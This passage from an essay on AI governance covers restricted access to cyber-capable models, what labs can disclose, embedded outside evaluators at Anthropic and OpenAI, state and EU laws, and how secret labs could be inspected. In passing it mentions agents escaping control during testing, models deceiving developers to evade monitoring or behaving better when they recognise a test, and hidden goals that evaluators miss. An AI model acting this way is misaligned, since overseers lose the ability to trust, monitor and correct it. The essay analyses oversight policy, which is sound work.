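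The main drawback of a single Western project is that it concentrates power, and a small secret project concentrates it in even fewer people. The small project also has hardly any of the single project's advantages, because it doesn't end competition between the other projects and can't count on the government's computers or guards.

### Who gets the most capable cyber models

By 2026 companies were deciding which outsiders could use their most capable models. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the general public, wanting defenders to have it first. Nolan (2026) reported that the company was concerned the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

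According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, most of the eleven outside launch partners were large American technology and security companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. The others included the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

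Anthropic itself invited about 150 more organisations in June, as Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* describes. This brought the total to around 200, in over 15 countries. 9to5Mac (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included Samsung and NATO. Anthropic had worked with the US government, the security industry and others before the expansion, but each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's own security requirements.

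Outsiders could learn a fair amount about the model from Anthropic's published system card, which included test results, and from its long account of how the model finds, reproduces and fixes flaws. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. But most outsiders couldn't use the model to check these claims, and the announcement didn't name the 40 or so additional organisations.

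OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, which it classed on 1 September as its first model at the Critical level of cyber risk. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. OpenAI chose the testers, and the version it began releasing more widely two days later refuses advanced cyber requests.

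The two hundred organisations with access to Anthropic's model don't control it. They use it on terms Anthropic sets, and Anthropic can cut them off. They can't retrain the model or check its weights for secret loyalties. Those that depend on it to protect their products may also hesitate to criticise Anthropic.

So far this kind of exclusivity hasn't lasted long. In the announcement that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. By September, anyone could use Claude Fable 5.1, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos* on the personal website mythos.one. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as the same model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. Open-weight models were only about four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

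This restricted access falls far short of what a coup would need. The public knew that the models existed and roughly what they could do, and several competitors were close behind. But a lead of a few months could matter much more if AI starts to speed up AI research. Senior staff at both companies could also use versions that customers couldn't, and outsiders have no regular way to find out how they use them.

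## What can be disclosed while the dangerous parts stay secret

Outsiders can learn how a company uses its unreleased models without having copies of them. Rivals and criminals gain most from model weights and training methods, while people who want to know whether a project is dangerous mostly need other information, such as test results and records of what went wrong. A laboratory can therefore keep its weights and methods secret and still tell the public a lot.

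### What each disclosure does

| What comes out | Finding errors | Rivals | Public control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone can study the model's internals | They get the model itself | Nobody can withdraw the model afterwards |
| Training methods | Experts can see how a flaw might have arisen | They save months of work | Little, since few officials could use the details |
| Capability levels | Outsiders know which dangers to check for | They may hurry, and they learn what is possible | Governments know when to step in |
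| Safety methods | Other experts can attack and improve them | They can build safer systems, and sometimes better products | Regulators know what they can require |
| Safety cases | Critics can find weak arguments and missing evidence | Little, without the technical details | People can see what risks a developer is taking with their lives |
| Incidents | Other developers can look for the same fault | Little, once the developer has fixed any security hole | People can check whether safeguards worked |
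| Goals | Little | They may calm down, if they believe the statement | People can object before the system exists |

Safety methods, safety cases, incidents and goals look like the best things to disclose. Bostrom took a broadly similar view, provided that openness about safety techniques doesn't reveal too much else.

Bostrom argues that people can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about what it can do. Developers soon notice if a model can't write working code, but a model with a hidden flaw may behave well for months. Outsiders therefore correct more mistakes about safety than about ability. Bostrom makes an exception for a group that is unusually altruistic and careful, because less conscientious outsiders might dilute its focus. Members of a small secret project would probably describe themselves this way even if the project were reckless.

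Openness about goals helps if rivals believe they would still gain if another developer succeeded. Bostrom suggests that developers could make such gains more credible by owning shares in one another or running joint research ventures.

The hardest decision is whether to disclose a system's capability level. In the race models, knowing how far ahead a rival is can make developers either more or less careful. Bostrom adds that seeing what a system does lets a government know when to take over the project, which may be good or bad depending on the government. Some people would tell only selected officials and experts, who might discuss the matter more calmly than the public. Others think the stakes are too high to leave the decisions to programmers, executives and government insiders.

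Developers can't always separate these items, because a convincing safety case may depend on details of how the company trained the model. One solution is to publish the case with passages removed and let an outsider who has read the full version judge the removals. In March 2026, METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, judged the removals from Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) counted five, four of them made to protect intellectual property. It thought one of those four passages was only commercially sensitive, but agreed that publishing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk.

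### Who looks, and what happens if they object

| Arrangement | Who sees what | When | What an objector can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher access without weights | Vetted outsiders put questions to the model | During internal use or before release | Publish the results |
| Embedded evaluators | A few outsiders see models, records and staff | During training and use | Publish, usually after the company removes some details |
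| Published safety case | Everyone sees the argument and part of the evidence | Ideally before each risky step | Criticise it in public |
| Incident reporting | An agency, and sometimes the public, learns what went wrong | Hours to weeks after the developer notices | Investigate or sue |
| Protected whistleblowing | An official hears what an employee knows | Whenever the employee decides to speak | Start an inquiry, while the law shields the employee |
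| Independent audit | An auditor compares records with a written standard | At fixed intervals | Refuse to approve the safeguards |

None of these people can stop a project by objecting unless a law or contract gives them that power. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research, and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Readers could then discount Anthropic's conclusion, but METR had no power to make the company act on the criticism.

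Under a stronger arrangement, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and a government would set a limit on it. In the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Those numbers are judgements, but it is reasonable to assume, as they do, that an assessor's doubts matter more if the company can't proceed until it has answered them.

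Unlike the other arrangements, whistleblowing doesn't need the developer's cooperation. It is also the only one that could reveal a project nobody outside has heard of.

### Ten thousand outside researchers

Daniel Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project goes much further than current practice. He proposes that:

- Chief executives state publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it.
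- Once a company's models reach agreed scores, it publishes its best internal results on every capability measure of interest.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers get access, through an API and under heavy monitoring, to every model the company is still using internally. They would try to make the models misbehave and do alignment research on them.
- The company publishes a safety case, keeps it up to date and invites comments. Its employees may criticise it online without asking permission.

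Companies would begin with voluntary commitments, and governments would turn them into rules. Kokotajlo is less sure of these measures than of the general case against secrecy.

He accepts that dangerous people would learn some things sooner, but thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this danger, since China's spies would probably get most of the information anyway and safety arguments wouldn't help China go faster. This is a fair answer about China, but a weaker one about criminals and small rivals, who have no comparable spies.

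Ten thousand people are also hard to vet. If each has a one in ten thousand chance of passing useful answers or access to somebody dangerous, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. The company could limit the damage by monitoring use and closing the account, and the weights would stay with the company. If vetting and monitoring took one employee for every hundred researchers, the company would need a hundred people for the job, more than many small secret projects would have in total.

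API access is also less suited to finding hidden goals. In the test by Marks and colleagues, the team that missed the model's hidden goal was the one that could only ask it questions. Ten thousand researchers asking questions would find many strange behaviours that a small team would never think to look for, but they might miss a deliberately hidden loyalty. A few people with much deeper access would have a better chance of finding it.

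### Whether the companies have let evaluators in

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Until then, outsiders had mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4, but outsiders learn little from such tests about what a company does with a model during training or internal use.

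Outsiders had looked at internal use before, on weaker terms. Companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could withdraw partway through for any reason and remove any non-public information about themselves. METR explicitly mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication but did not ask for their approval.

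Anthropic has gone furthest, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to get employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

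Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thought the removal was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For instance, the biosecurity group SecureBio does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that the six evaluators will spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's documents, and that whatever they don't reach will go unreviewed. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. The Hugging Face investigators also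 had trouble keeping up, with only 1,300 records to review.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe what each will do:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will check whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether any model has tried it during internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice.
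- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

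This work is useful, but the assessors have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious complaint about management is unlikely to talk under that rule.

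Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that, in a footnote, OpenAI admits METR's task is narrower than the one METR proposed. Zvi adds that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

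Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company fired him. He accuses OpenAI of quietly walking back Altman's promise, and two other dismissed safety researchers agree. All three have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also know how it treats outside investigators. OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

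By late 2026 Anthropic had largely done what Amodei pledged, on a small scale, while OpenAI had done part of what Altman promised. The assessments have barely begun, so it is too early to say much about how well they work. But METR lists two shorter exercises that each found previously unknown weaknesses. In these three-week exercises, at Anthropic in March and OpenAI in October, outsiders attacked the systems that monitor the companies' own agents.

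Each evaluator is another organisation that thieves can attack. METR disclosed that in 2026 somebody stole one of its access keys for public models, though it believes the thief got nothing sensitive. Evaluators may also want future business from the company they are judging. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

### Laws that reach inside a laboratory

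Voluntary access lasts only as long as the company wants it to, so several governments have made some disclosure compulsory.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has covered anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use of their models. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of these internal risks. They may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must explain why.

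All developers above the computing threshold, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They also must not punish staff responsible for safety who report a serious danger to the authorities. As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and has no whistleblower protections of its own.

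The European Union places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models' weights and report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. The EU's general whistleblower law protects staff who report violations.

| Rule | Internal deployment | Developer below the thresholds | Military programme |
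|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | No | No |
| RAISE Act | Yes, for large developers | No | No |
| EU duties | Mostly once the developer also puts the model on the market | Documentation duties at most | Not if the use is exclusively military |
| White House accord | Yes, if the audits cover it | No, only the six signatories | No |

Illinois's SB 315 is another state measure on frontier AI. No American state can regulate the federal armed forces, whatever its law requires of companies.

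A small group's legal duties depend heavily on these thresholds. If a chip does about 400 trillion useful operations a second, 70,000 chips would reach California's compute threshold in about six weeks, but 1,000 chips would take almost eight years. A well-funded group like SSI might therefore have to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but with no revenue it wouldn't have to publish a risk framework. The new approach that Steven Byrnes imagines needs little compute and could stay below California's threshold altogether. It might reach the European threshold in under ten months on 1,000 chips, but a group that sold nothing in Europe would have no duties there.

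SB 53's definitions also leave gaps for large companies. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could reasonably argue that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face fit neither definition.

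Governments can also use older laws. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, alleging that it endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). The office had subpoenaed OpenAI the month before. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

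The state is asking for $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more.

### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it sets no penalties. Anthropic and OpenAI mention the accord when they explain their work with outside evaluators, so it may already have had some effect.

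Gan's model can be used to estimate how much audits could reduce the risk if they did make companies take more care. In the model, three racing laboratories that each give 5% of their computing power to safety research face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule made every laboratory raise that share to 25%, the chance would fall to about 54%. That is a large improvement, but most of the danger would remain because the laboratories would still gain as much as before from hurrying.

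The accord does nothing about companies that haven't signed it, including every Chinese developer. Signatories also can't be sure that other signatories are complying unless auditors publish enough detail.

### One laboratory with many overseers

A joint international project would bring rivals into the same laboratory. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, which twelve countries founded in 1954. Each member state has one vote on its governing council. But CERN's founding agreement forbids military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. An AI project that kept its core work secret could therefore copy CERN's governance but not its openness.

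Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, may be a closer match. Countries paid for a shared satellite network and voted roughly in proportion to their investment. The United States had a majority at first, but its share fell as other countries joined and used the network more. Members could own part of the system and help run it without all having to learn how to build satellites.

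In an AI version, a small staff with security clearances would hold the weights and methods in guarded buildings. Every member country could send inspectors, see the safety case and incident records, and use the finished models through an API. Starting a much larger training run might require a two-thirds vote of the members. The members would no longer have to race one another, and the project would have reviewers who trained in different places and have different reasons to be suspicious.

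The inspectors could also leak secrets. If 25 countries sent four people each, the project would have a hundred more insiders. At the leak rates estimated earlier, the chance that at least one of them exposes something within five years is between 0.2% and 66%. Some would probably be spies from the start. The project could reduce the harm by showing inspectors test results and records but not the training code, although they would then miss some mistakes.

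It is also unclear who could make the project keep its own rules. Forethought, discussing a single Western project, suggests limiting the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians, but it has seen no plan that seems nearly strong enough. An international project has an extra protection because a country that feels cheated can withdraw its money and tell everyone why. This won't help much if all the computers are in one country and surrounded by its army. Spreading them across several countries would make them harder to seize, but would also make the project somewhat slower and less secure.

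Getting started may be the biggest obstacle. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. America would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, wanted the bombs banned first, and the talks failed. A country that leads in AI would likewise want inspections before it gave up its lead, while its rivals would want it to give up the lead first. Countries that stayed out of the agreement could keep racing, and might hurry more if they saw most of the world's talent going into one laboratory.

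### Checking a laboratory that keeps secrets

Inspectors can verify some claims without learning the secrets behind them. They can count chips and measure electricity use fairly easily. To find out what the chips are doing, they might use a method that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. Each chip would occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would keep a full record of its training runs, and inspectors would check that fingerprints from randomly chosen chips matched a run the developer had declared. They could also repeat small parts of that run to test whether the record was genuine.

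Suppose a site has 70,000 chips and its owner secretly uses 5% of them for a forbidden project. Inspectors who check 60 chips at random have about a 95% chance of picking at least one used for the project. If the project uses only 0.1% of the chips, the chance falls to 6%, and inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips to get back to 95%.

A company could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its full safety case before a training run and show the text to a regulator only if something went wrong. The regulator could then tell whether the company had rewritten the safety case since, but not whether the original was honest.

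Inspectors could also test a secret model inside a sealed computer that shows them only the score. American and Russian experts worked on a similar idea in the late 1990s for checking plutonium from nuclear weapons. Their device measured the material and displayed only whether it passed, so the inspectors learned nothing about the design. Both sides had to trust the device, and it never went into regular use. An AI test could also mislead inspectors, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

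All these methods require inspectors to know which buildings to visit. Before 1991, Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium at Tuwaitha, where international inspectors regularly checked its declared reactors. The inspectors hadn't asked to see the other buildings, and at the time they had little practical power to do so. A developer could similarly show inspectors one data centre and train its strongest model in another.

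If rival companies have agreed to slow down, even imperfect inspections are valuable because they shorten the time a company can break the agreement unnoticed. But inspectors would mostly be checking computing power, which becomes a less reliable indicator of a model's capabilities as methods improve. They also can't confirm that a model has the goals its developers intended, since even the developers can't reliably measure this.

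A small project that uses little computing power and has told nobody it exists won't have any inspectors. Only its own members could report a danger, and SB 53's protection for safety staff doesn't apply if the project has stayed below 10^26 operations.
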